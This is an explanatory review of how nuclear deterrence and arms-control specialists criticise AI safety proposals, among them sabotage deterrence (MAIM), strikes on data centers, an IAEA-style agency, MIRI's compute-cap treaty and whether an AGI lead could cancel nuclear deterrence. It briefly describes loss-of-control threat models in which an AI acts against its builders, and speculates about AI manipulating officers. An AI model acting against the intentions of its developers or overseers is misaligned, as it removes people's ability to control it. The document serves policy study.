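# Nuclear Strategists and Arms-Control Practitioners on AI Safety Proposals: Deterrence by Sabotage, Strikes on Data Centers and an International AI Agency

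## The proposals, the critics and the nuclear ideas behind both

Since 2023, researchers and executives worried about where artificial intelligence (AI) is heading have proposed ways to control it that borrow from nuclear weapons policy. Some want rival states to deter one another from racing ahead by threatening sabotage. Others want an international inspection agency, a worldwide ban on certain kinds of AI, or a treaty that states would enforce by bombing data centers. Specialists in nuclear deterrence and arms control have criticized nearly all of these proposals. They argue that the nuclear comparison is misleading, or that its proponents have misunderstood how deterrence, escalation and inspection work.

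The proposals mainly target superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Many authors expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive work, to come first. Exact definitions vary by author, as do the dangers they have in mind. One danger is that a state with superintelligence could dominate every other state. Another is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of everyone, including the state or company that built it. A government that fears only domination may still want to build superintelligence first, but one that fears loss of control has reason to want nobody to build it.

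### Deterrence

Deterrence means discouraging an act by making it seem not worth doing. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail, while deterrence by punishment threatens harm in response even if the act succeeds. *Refining MAIM*, an April 2025 essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit in California, illustrates both with the example of an invasion. Arming an ally so that it can resist is denial, and threatening the invader with economic sanctions is punishment.

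A toy calculation shows the difference between denial and punishment. Suppose a state thinks an attack will succeed with probability p, values success at G, and expects the attack to bring losses of C. If it weighs these rationally, it attacks when p × G is greater than C. Denial lowers p, and punishment raises C. Real leaders do not calculate this neatly, but Abecassis needs to assume only that they respond to gains and losses to some degree.

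Abecassis's other conditions concern the threat itself. The state making the threat has to communicate the trigger, meaning the event that would set off its response, and be able to see when that event has happened. It also needs the capability and the will to follow through, and its opponent has to believe it has both. Will is often the weaker of the two, because carrying out a threat can hurt the state that made it. Abecassis calls the trigger a "red line", as many strategists do, but in AI policy that phrase more often means a capability or use that an international agreement would forbid.

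Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organization with a long history in nuclear strategy, sorts the ways of averting an attack on AI projects into three categories. Denial and punishment make an attack less attractive, while the third category, reassurance and reward, makes peace more attractive. His paper appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025).

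Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the most extreme form of deterrence by punishment: each side can destroy the other even after being struck first. It depends on a secure second strike, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate, such as missile submarines hidden at sea. These forces make a disarming first strike impossible, because no attack can destroy all of the enemy's nuclear weapons before they are used. Michael Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026) that this guaranteed retaliation was the true source of the Cold War's nuclear peace. Both sides toyed with weapons and doctrines for striking first, he writes, but their senior leaders always recognized that a large nuclear strike would be futile. MAD was thus more a condition than an agreement, and it did not require the superpowers to sign anything or trust each other.

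Strategists also distinguish a preemptive attack, which responds to an enemy who is about to attack, from a preventive attack, which aims to stop a future threat from growing, perhaps years before it matures. Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished reactor in Iraq, was preventive. The difference matters in law and diplomacy because a state can claim self-defense far more easily for a preemptive attack than for a preventive one. Writers on AI tend to use the two words interchangeably.

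### Nonproliferation

MAD describes relations between states that already have large nuclear arsenals. A separate set of institutions exists to keep other states from building their own. The Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, failed. President Eisenhower later suggested a more modest body in his "Atoms for Peace" speech, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) explains that the agency's statute gives it two jobs. It promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy, and it tries to ensure that those uses do not serve military purposes. For the second job it operates safeguards, which are the accounting, monitoring and inspection that check whether a state is diverting nuclear material to weapons.

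The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) followed in 1968. It allowed the five states that had already tested nuclear weapons (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) to keep them, and those states agreed to negotiate toward disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards, and in return the treaty recognized their right to civil nuclear technology. The treaty binds only the states that join, and India, Israel and Pakistan never have. The IAEA cannot force a violator to comply. It reports the matter to the UN Security Council, whose response depends on politics.

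Even so, Afina and Lewis wrote in June 2023 that the IAEA had been extraordinarily successful, except in Iraq in the late 1980s. They credited it with discovering several violations and helping to reverse the offender's behavior in every case but North Korea's. That record is much of the reason the agency appeals to people looking for a way to govern AI.

### The proposals

The airstrike proposal came first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, published it in TIME on March 29, 2023, in response to an open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause their largest projects for six months. He expected that building a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current conditions would kill everyone on Earth, so he considered the pause far too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs (the computations that produce an AI model), with no exceptions for governments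 or militaries. States would track every sale of GPUs, the chips that do most of this computing. If a country outside the agreement assembled a large cluster of them, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike."

In addenda over the next two days, Yudkowsky said he meant conventional weapons, not nuclear ones. He did mean the strike to go ahead even if the target country threatened nuclear retaliation. He granted that attacking a state for breaking an agreement it never signed would be extraordinary, offered Osirak as a precedent, and said he did not expect governments to adopt the policy. He also called such a strike preemptive, but most strategists would call it preventive unless they shared his view that the training run itself might be the lethal act.

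OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, took a milder line two months later. *Governance of superintelligence* (May 22, 2023), by its leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, said the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. Any project above a certain level of capability, or of compute (the computing power used to train or run AI), would answer to an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Models below the threshold would be exempt. Companies might adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily at first, and individual countries might follow. Altman and his colleagues did not propose to stop superintelligence, and thought that doing so would require something like a global surveillance regime and might still fail. The proposed authority would be stronger than the IAEA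 in some respects, since the IAEA has no general power to tell a state which reactors it may run.

The focus shifted from treaties to threats in March 2025, when Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that no great power would tolerate a rival building an AI capable of dominating it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), deliberately echoing mutual assured destruction (MAD). Under MAIM, rivals deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. The strategy combines deterrence with nonproliferation, to keep advanced chips and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists, and competitiveness, to keep the United States from falling behind.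 Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered the paper's critics that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

Their reply came out on September 22, 2025, the same day as the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which its organizers launched during the UN General Assembly. The call asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on specific prohibitions, with robust enforcement. It leaves the choice of prohibitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats, but its examples cover both uses of AI, such as giving it authority to launch nuclear weapons, and the behavior of AI systems themselves. According to the OECD's AI policy website, the call had more than 200 prominent signatories and 50 organizations behind it at the launch. The campaign now lists more than 300 prominent signatories and 90 organizations, and the signatories include 15 winners of Nobel or Turing prizes.

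The most detailed of the plans is a draft treaty that MIRI published in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (total arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, exceeded the limit at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Nobody could keep more than 16 top-end AI chips, or their equivalent (about $500,000 worth in 2025), outside a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research toward superintelligence, and enforcement would range from sanctions to disrupting a forbidden project.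 Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the treaty does not exist.

An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), drew openly on the NPT and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. It said that despite interest in international governance, almost nobody had tried to draft a concrete text.

These proposals draw on different parts of nuclear history, so a good criticism of one may not apply to the others. MAIM draws on MAD, in which fear restrains states that can already hurt each other. OpenAI's agency and the draft treaties draw on the NPT and the IAEA, under which states accept limits and let others check their compliance. Yudkowsky's proposed airstrikes follow a third precedent, the occasional use of force against a state that will not accept the limits.

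### Why nuclear models

The most obvious reason to compare AI with nuclear technology was the scale of the risk. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Elon Musk went further and rated AI as the greater risk. People who believe this have few precedents to draw on. OpenAI's post cites nuclear energy and synthetic biology as technologies whose risks the world had to start managing before harm occurred.

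Familiarity also drew people to the nuclear analogy. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) says that when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, technologists and officials scrambled for a way to understand what was coming, and officials already knew the nuclear institutions. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich notes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that Altman named the IAEA as a precedent in testimony to the US Senate in May 2023. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called for a similar agency at the Security Council that July. The Chinese paper *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (2025), whose title warns of a "nuclear analogy trap", treats Henry Kissinger and the Harvard scholar Graham Allison as the leading advocates of learning from nuclear controls. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that explicitly draw on the nuclear domain.

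Another, more technical reason is that nuclear controls work largely because a bomb needs rare materials that inspectors can count, and chips seem to play a similar role in frontier AI. Hendrycks and colleagues liken chips to uranium. Scher and colleagues base their verification scheme on the fact that AI chips are expensive and specialized, come from a concentrated supply chain, and are needed by the thousand.

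Finally, nuclear history offers examples of restraint between enemies. MAD can hold even if the American and Chinese presidents neither like nor believe each other, and inspections exist because promises alone are not enough. People who expect superintelligence soon, and see no time to build trust first, are drawn to the nuclear examples largely for this reason.

### The critics

Critics from different professions tend to attack different proposals. Deterrence scholars have mostly addressed MAIM and the claim behind it, that a lead in AI could overturn the balance of power. Three of them at RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), responded within the month in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, which doubted that threats of sabotage would produce stability. James Fearon, a Stanford political scientist known for his work on why states go to war, argues in a paper for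 the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AGI would not undo mutual nuclear vulnerability. Edward Geist, also at RAND, wrote *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, a 2023 book on AI and nuclear warfare, and is a co-author of Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*.

People with expertise in inspections criticized the proposed inspection agency. Patricia Lewis, then director of the international security program at Chatham House, a London policy institute, and Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN's disarmament research institute, wrote that governance models from outside the nuclear field would suit AI better. Ian Stewart, a nonproliferation specialist, had reached a similar conclusion earlier that month. His article, *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (Stewart, 2023), responded directly to OpenAI's post less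 than three weeks after it appeared.

Another group, based at universities, studies arms control and military technology. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, ask which technologies states can inspect without exposing their secrets, and think AI is among the worst candidates. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, object to the whole nuclear analogy. Michael Horowitz directs Perry World House, a global policy center at the University of Pennsylvania, and Lauren Kahn is an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. A July 2026 paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP) made a similar criticism, calling it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap.

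AI safety advocates have also criticized MAIM, and some of the sharpest objections came from people who take superintelligence entirely seriously. Abecassis tested MAIM against conditions drawn partly from Mazarr's earlier work on deterrence and concluded that, as written, it was unlikely to deter anyone reliably. He then helped write MIRI's treaty. Peter Wildeford, who wrote the essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* with Oscar Delaney, also writes from within AI safety. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an AI safety think tank, breaks the argument for MAIM into three claims and examines the grounds for believing each.

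There are also links in the other direction. Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons with first-hand experience of treaty inspection, signed the call for red lines. So did Hendrycks, whose own proposal relies on threats. Miles Brundage, whom OpenAI's leaders thanked in their 2023 post on superintelligence, wrote one of the papers in the RAND and Perry World House collection. For its part of that project, RAND accepted gifts from Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, both prominent funders of AI safety work, though it states that donors have no influence over its findings.

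## How to tell an expertise gap from a difference between AI and nuclear weapons

Nuclear specialists' objections to AI proposals fall into three kinds, which are easy to confuse. The proposal may ignore established knowledge of deterrence or arms control, which is an expertise gap. AI may differ from nuclear weapons in a way that matters to the proposal, which is a disanalogy. Or the specialist and the proposer may disagree about what AI will do, which is a forecast dispute. Understanding deterrence gives a nuclear specialist no special authority on whether superintelligence is coming. But if a deterrence scholar's objection would hold for any weapon, AI researchers cannot dismiss it as a failure to grasp superintelligence.

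### A test for objections

The first step is to assume that everything the proposal says about AI is true, including how soon superintelligence will come, how much power it will give its owner and how dangerous it will be. If an objection fails under that assumption, the dispute is about forecasts. For example, a critic might say that no state would risk war over a rival's AI project because AI will shift the balance of power slowly, as electricity did. That objection fails if the first state to build superintelligence could dominate all the others. The critic may still be right, because the forecast may be wrong, but settling the matter takes evidence about AI rather than about deterrence.

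If the objection still stands, the next question is what it rests on. Some objections rest on facts about deterrence and arms control that hold for any weapon. For example, a threat deters only if the opponent believes it, and inspectors have to be able to see what they are checking. Such an objection exposes an expertise gap if the proposal overlooked the point. An objection that rests on a physical or political fact specific to nuclear weapons, such as the radioactivity of plutonium or the fact that governments built the first bombs, instead shows a difference between AI and nuclear weapons.

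Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives an example of an expertise gap in *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), written with James McKeon. He complains that AI thinkers often confuse two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA looks inside a state to check that its civilian nuclear program really is civilian. Arms-control verification works between states and helps each party judge whether the other is keeping to agreed limits. It can be very intrusive, as under the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, or entirely remote, as with the monitoring network for nuclear tests. Anyone who proposes "IAEA-style" checks on whether a rival superpower is respecting a cap has confused the two, and that is an error about nuclear verification regardless of how AI develops.

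Accepting the forecast of how powerful superintelligence will be sometimes makes an objection stronger. Mazarr argues that under MAIM, a state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could then block the attack. This problem becomes more serious the more power one thinks superintelligence confers, so the objection cannot be a dispute about the forecast. It rests on a general point about deterrence, that a threat does little to deter a target that can escape it by moving fast enough.

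Many objections have parts of different kinds, which are best tested separately. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, notes that some nuclear arms-control agreements rested partly on both sides' acceptance of parity and mutual vulnerability. If a lead in AI could become a lasting monopoly, the leader would have no such reason to accept limits. This difference between AI and nuclear weapons depends on a forecast. If leads turn out to be small and temporary, both sides may value early warning of each other's progress enough to allow some monitoring. Daley therefore calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic". He borrows the arms controllers' methods for reasoning about observation, access and secrecy, but not their assumption that the rivals are evenly matched.

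A difference between AI and nuclear weapons can weaken the case for a proposal or the case against it. An AI treaty modeled on the NPT may lack the conditions that made the NPT possible. Hatz reports the view of Boudreaux and colleagues that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop further proliferation. But critics can rely on nuclear assumptions too. Anyone who expects rivals to find a stable arrangement by trial and error, as the superpowers eventually did, assumes they will have time. According to an essay in RAND's *Research and Commentary*, nuclear strategy allowed time for adaptation and AGI will not. Critics' own plans need the same scrutiny. For example, the name of Frelinger and Mueller's plan in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) recalls Cold War planning for forces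 that could ride out an attack and then retaliate.

### "AI has no fissile material"

One common objection to an IAEA for AI is that inspection cannot work, because inspectors can count the enriched uranium or plutonium a bomb needs, but AI has no equivalent. Horowitz and Kahn make a more developed case of this kind, but this simple version is enough to show how the test works.

The objection that superintelligence contains no plutonium points to a difference between AI and nuclear weapons. It would hold even if the proposal's forecast were right and superintelligence were close and could kill everyone, so it does not dispute the forecast. As worded, it also does not expose ignorance of arms control in general. It rests on a fact of nuclear physics. Just two isotopes of two elements are suitable for the cores of nuclear weapons, as Panda explains in an essay for the Federation of American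 Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026).

It also assumes that nothing except fissile material could do the same job. Inspectors generally need something scarce and countable that the forbidden activity requires. Advanced chips meet much of that description, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds the parallel with nuclear material genuine. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a single company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes the supply of uranium and nuclear equipment as relatively decentralized. On this point, AI may be easier to control than nuclear weapons.

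*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares AI development to the production of enriched uranium and finds the parallel imperfect but encouraging. Miners dig up uranium ore, mills turn it into a concentrate called yellowcake, and enrichment plants turn that into low- or high-enriched uranium. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, which developers use to train a model that falls below or above some level of capability. One imperfection that weakens the comparison is that chips process data, whereas uranium is itself the material processed.

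A chip is more like a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, than like uranium itself. A state that diverts uranium to a bomb leaves a gap in the accounts, but a chip is still in its rack after a forbidden training run. An inspector who has counted every chip still needs to know what the chips were doing. Inspectors can get some evidence of what centrifuges were doing, because enrichment scatters distinctive particles that can turn up in samples taken some distance away. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* finds no obvious equivalent for AI, and warns that inspectors may have to detect some violations through limited access to code, hardware or models, which nuclear inspectors have never had to do.

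Two more differences favor the critic. Chips are not radioactive, so border guards cannot detect them the way they might detect smuggled plutonium. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished system, can copy them at almost no cost.

A dangerous amount of compute is also much harder to specify than a dangerous amount of nuclear material. The IAEA uses a "significant quantity", commonly taken to mean roughly enough material for one Nagasaki-type bomb, a definition discussed in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025). Panda points out that physics lets experts work out such amounts mostly in advance. With compute, the result also depends on the data, the training methods and the design of the system.

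The simple objection therefore fails, but a better one is that counting chips does not reveal how they are used, and no law of physics determines how many are dangerous. This better objection is partly a disagreement about the future of AI. MIRI's draft treaty assumes that dangerous AI will continue to need large numbers of specialized chips, while a critic may expect better algorithms to remove that need.

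### Nuclear thresholds were negotiated

A related objection comes from Klyman and Piliero, who argue that there are "hard lines" between peaceful and military nuclear work but no similar line dividing AI systems. A power plant can run without anyone enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel, but a model that helps chemists make new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

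Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA at the University of Vienna, disputes the nuclear half of this comparison. In an essay published by RWTH Aachen University, she writes that most proliferation crises have been about where the line between harmful and beneficial uses lies. People draw such lines through political, legal and technical negotiation rather than finding them in the technology itself. The nonproliferation regime ended up with the instruments states would accept, which were not necessarily the most foolproof.

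The enrichment limit supports her point. The IAEA's first safeguards glossary, from 1980, classified uranium enriched to 20% or more as directly usable in weapons. Uranium's properties don't change abruptly at 20%. Moore was responding to a recent article by Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists about the proliferation risk of uranium enriched below 20%.

Negotiators also had to decide how much uncertainty to accept. Daley recounts that early in 1963 Khrushchev was offering three on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive nuclear test ban, while Washington wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but both numbers were political rather than scientific judgments about how much doubt a government could tolerate. The talks failed, and the treaty that followed that year did not ban underground tests.

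Röhrlich also objects to the idea that the horror of Hiroshima convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several leading figures of the early nuclear age thought they could not prevent that spread, and the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to set up. A critic who says that AI needs its own Hiroshima before governments will act is relying on a simplified history.

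Her argument rebuts the claim that AI control must fail because AI has no natural threshold, but it does not show that any particular threshold would work. Nuclear negotiators could at least bargain over measurable quantities such as kilograms, percentages and numbers of inspections. A compute limit such as MIRI's 10^24 FLOP is also measurable, though a ban on "dangerous capabilities" may not set a limit that anyone can measure.

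### Is the analogy worth using?

The nuclear analogy is now so common that it is hard to avoid. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) finds it throughout government rhetoric and media coverage. In 2024 a commission advising the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Strategists have their own reason to use the analogy. In the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* (2025), Iskander Rehman notes that no other body of thought in strategic studies quite rivals nuclear deterrence theory.

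Hatz makes the most careful case for keeping the analogy. She argues that much of the literature uses nuclear history in ways that do not require AI to be similar, so critics who list differences miss the point. Nuclear history provides concepts for describing rivalry, including how AI rivalry differs from nuclear rivalry, as well as warnings. Boudreaux and colleagues, for example, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it looked like an attempt to lock in American dominance, and they expect rivals to read a lopsided AI proposal the same way. And because governments seriously discussed international control of atomic energy in the 1940s, people today can propose something equally ambitious for AI without seeming ridiculous.

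This is a good argument for studying nuclear history but a weaker one for copying nuclear policy. Anyone who borrows a mechanism such as mutual vulnerability or material accounting relies on the conditions that made it work, so the differences between AI and nuclear weapons matter a great deal.

Gibbons shows how one comparison can both help and mislead. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of a few companies can decide to release an AI model that might eventually harm millions. The comparison is useful as a warning about concentrated power. But the harm from a released model would come later, through people who misuse it, and nuclear weapons have no counterpart to a public release.

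### Why the two sides talk past each other

The RAND paper by Predd and colleagues diagnoses the wider dispute over AGI and proposes a way out. In their account published by Fudan University for Chinese readers, one camp insists on rapid progress, the other sees AI as an existential threat, and both overlook a question that should concern them, which is how people can keep the ability to direct their own future. Predd and colleagues call this ability agency, and pair it with optionality, or keeping choices open. They think agency has two prerequisites that depend on each other: a way of living with AI in which people retain meaningful control, and a security order stable enough to let them build it. Though rivals, the United States and China both want to avoid losing the capacity for self-determination.

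Predd and colleagues try to avoid the dispute over forecasts by finding goals that make sense on either forecast. That may help governments, but the dispute explains only some of the friction between nuclear specialists and AI safety advocates. For example, Mazarr takes superintelligence seriously and still rejects MAIM.

In February 2026, the Federation of American Scientists held a roundtable with more than 60 people from national security, nuclear and AI policy. Several described a "translation problem" between communities that do not yet share language, assumptions or incentives. Policymakers often knew too little about current models to write precise rules, and AI developers knew too little about nuclear operations and crisis decisions to foresee how their systems might behave in those settings. Participants also disliked Washington's habit of invoking the Manhattan Project, because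 it obscures the fact that private companies, not the government, build most advanced AI.

Panda and McKeon add that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, though technology also limited what was possible, and they expect the same of AI. Engineers who treat verification mainly as a technical problem and diplomats who treat it mainly as a bargaining problem can therefore disagree for a long time without noticing that they are discussing different problems.

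### Money and interests

A funder's wishes don't change which kind of objection someone has made, but they are a reason to check some claims more carefully than others. Forecasts, such as when superintelligence will arrive, deserve the most suspicion because nobody can look up the answer, as they could for a claim about what the IAEA counts.

The collection by Kreps and colleagues lists RAND's donors, who include the AI safety funders Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, as well as Good Ventures, Longview and Founders Pledge. Another RAND report on AGI has a similar list. If the money had an effect, it most likely made RAND treat AGI as more urgent than it otherwise might have. The donors' influence is harder to see in the conclusions, because the collection includes two arguments that a donor worried about an AI race would not ask for. Fearon argues that AGI would leave mutual nuclear vulnerability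 intact, and Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make the world more stable.

Similarly, participants in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable doubted that the IAEA model would suit AI, even though the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, funded and partnered on the roundtable.

Schmidt and Wang, who co-wrote the MAIM proposal, have interests too. Both made their careers in technology companies, and their strategy would let companies keep building advanced systems short of a bid for dominance. That suits the industry much better than the halt MIRI wants, though the strategy would also make the industry's data centers targets.

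The nuclear specialists also have a stake, since they gain an audience if AI policy needs their knowledge. Panda and McKeon's essay, for example, promotes a new project of McKeon's and proposes an exchange between verification experts. But the many nuclear specialists who say that nuclear models fit AI badly are arguing against their own interest.

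## Would a lead in AI cancel nuclear deterrence?

MAIM and the calls to race toward superintelligence both depend on the premise that the first state to build it could dominate all others, including those with nuclear weapons. If that is wrong, governments have much less reason to sabotage a rival's project and less reason to hurry their own.

The forecast that a lead in AI would cancel nuclear deterrence is partly about submarines, missiles and launch orders, which nuclear specialists know better than AI researchers do. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, complain that discussions of military AI generally leave out nuclear deterrence. They argue that the winner of the AGI race will not rule the world unless AGI disrupts deterrence. They also argue that such a disruption would make the world far more dangerous whoever wins, because states would take desperate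 measures to keep their ability to retaliate.

### Fearon's argument

James Fearon makes the fullest case that deterrence would survive, in his paper for the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He uses "AGI" for everything from current models to superintelligence, and says he has no considered view on AI systems that act on their own. He starts from what strategists call the nuclear revolution, meaning how nuclear weapons changed relations between states. He follows the strategist Thomas Schelling, who stressed that a state could now devastate its enemy's population without first defeating its army. Many people instead attribute the change to the size of the explosions.

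Before nuclear weapons, a country's safety from invasion depended on its troops, its economy and its allies. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure. Fearon compares great-power war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which favors the stronger side. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a side with weaker conventional forces can win if it cares more about the outcome.

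So even explosive economic growth from AI would not let a state conquer a nuclear-armed rival. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote about AI and nuclear deterrence in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, made a similar point in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit that covers AI risk. They said the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic strength but still cannot make it do much against its will.

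AI could cancel nuclear deterrence only if it gave its owner either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defense. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines at sea, missiles on trucks, bombers that may already be airborne and any hidden weapons, all at about the same time. Fearon argues that however good the AI's analysis, the strike would still depend on a vast amount of hardware working exactly as intended, through thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse against the real enemy. AI could run simulations, but its owner could not tell whether the odds it gave were reliable.

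The intended victim can also make the problem harder by building decoys or by hiding weapons on the seabed, in remote orbits or inside the attacker's own country. Fearon reports a colleague's suggestion that if AI ever made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake, where anti-submarine forces could not reach them.

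Fearon thinks perfect missile defense would be even harder to achieve. Attackers can use missiles that change course unpredictably and surround the real warheads with cheap decoys. They could also deliver a nuclear weapon without a missile, for example by smuggling it in. Smugglers get huge volumes of drugs across borders, and Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defenses could not stop. Winter-Levy cites an estimate of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might block North Korea's missiles but would not stop Russia's.

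Fearon also considers limits on any intelligence, however great. An AI cannot break the laws of physics. It cannot predict which plan a general will choose by tossing a coin in private, because it lacks the necessary detailed information about the toss. It also cannot predict whether a war in 2028 would turn nuclear, because the answer depends on too many interactions that nobody can observe. Turning a brilliant weapon design into a working military force also takes factories, training and thousands of decisions by people who disagree with each other.

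He admits that these limits are loose. Someone can always suppose that AI will brainwash the officers who control the weapons, and he has no answer to that. But he thinks that anyone who believes AI will have godlike powers has no case for racing to build it, because nobody could trust even their own government with such a system. The only rational policy then, he argues, would be to stop all work on it everywhere, by force if necessary. Yudkowsky wants something close to this, but his reason is that humans would lose control of the AI.

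### How reliable would a first strike have to be?

A disarming strike needs a very low failure rate to destroy every target. Suppose a country has 200 nuclear targets, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest. The chance of destroying all of them is 0.99^200, or about 13%, and on average two survive. For a 90% chance of destroying them all, the failure rate per target could be no more than about 1 in 1,900. Even one survivor can matter a great deal, since Winter-Levy estimates that one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

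The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that the attacker succeeds or fails against each target independently. If one AI system is finding most of the targets, it may well succeed or fail with all of them together. In the extreme case, the method has a 99% chance of working perfectly and a 1% chance of failing completely. The chance of destroying any single target is still 99%, but the chance of destroying all 200 rises from 13% to 99%.

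A milder case gives a similar result. If the tracking works, which has a 95% chance, the attacker destroys each target with a probability of 99.9%. If decoys defeat the tracking, which has a 5% chance, half the targets survive. The chance of destroying every target is then about 78%, even though the average success rate per target has dropped to 97%.

Correlation therefore helps the attacker, and the number of steps matters less than Fearon suggests. But the attack's success now depends entirely on whether the method works at all, which the attacker cannot test in advance. In the second example, if the method fails, about 100 targets survive.

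Disabling the command system would change the calculation even more, because an attacker that could stop the launch order from reaching anyone would not need 200 separate successes, at least at first. Fearon replies that the effect would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications came back.

Some states have also prepared to retaliate without orders. Lalwani says in the 80,000 Hours interview that British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if he or she concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system known as Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to retaliate automatically if it detected signs that the leadership was gone.

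Missile defense makes an imperfect strike less risky. If each of the 200 targets held one warhead and defenses stopped 90% of the warheads that survived the strike, the chance that none got through would rise from 13% to 82%. But if a fully loaded submarine survived, the same defenses would almost certainly let several warheads through.

Nuclear specialists disagree about how much damage is too much, which is a political question. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the remaining 10% would still devastate the United States. American policy has long favored "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. On that view, an AI advantage can be valuable even if it falls well short of making a disarming strike possible.

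### Geist on decoys and computation

Edward Geist of RAND goes further than Fearon. To carry out a disarming strike, an attacker has to combine sonar, radar, satellite images and intercepted signals into one picture of where the weapons are, a task called sensor fusion. In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, as Fearon summarizes it, Geist uses results from theoretical computer science to argue that this is computationally intractable. He argues that the information is too limited and the problem too complex for any computer, probably including a quantum computer.

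Such a problem can arise in sensor fusion, where someone has to decide which sonar contact, radar trace and satellite image belong to the same submarine. With three or more sensors, finding the best overall match is in general NP-hard, so the known methods that guarantee the best answer can become hopelessly slow as the number of contacts grows, and every decoy adds to that number.

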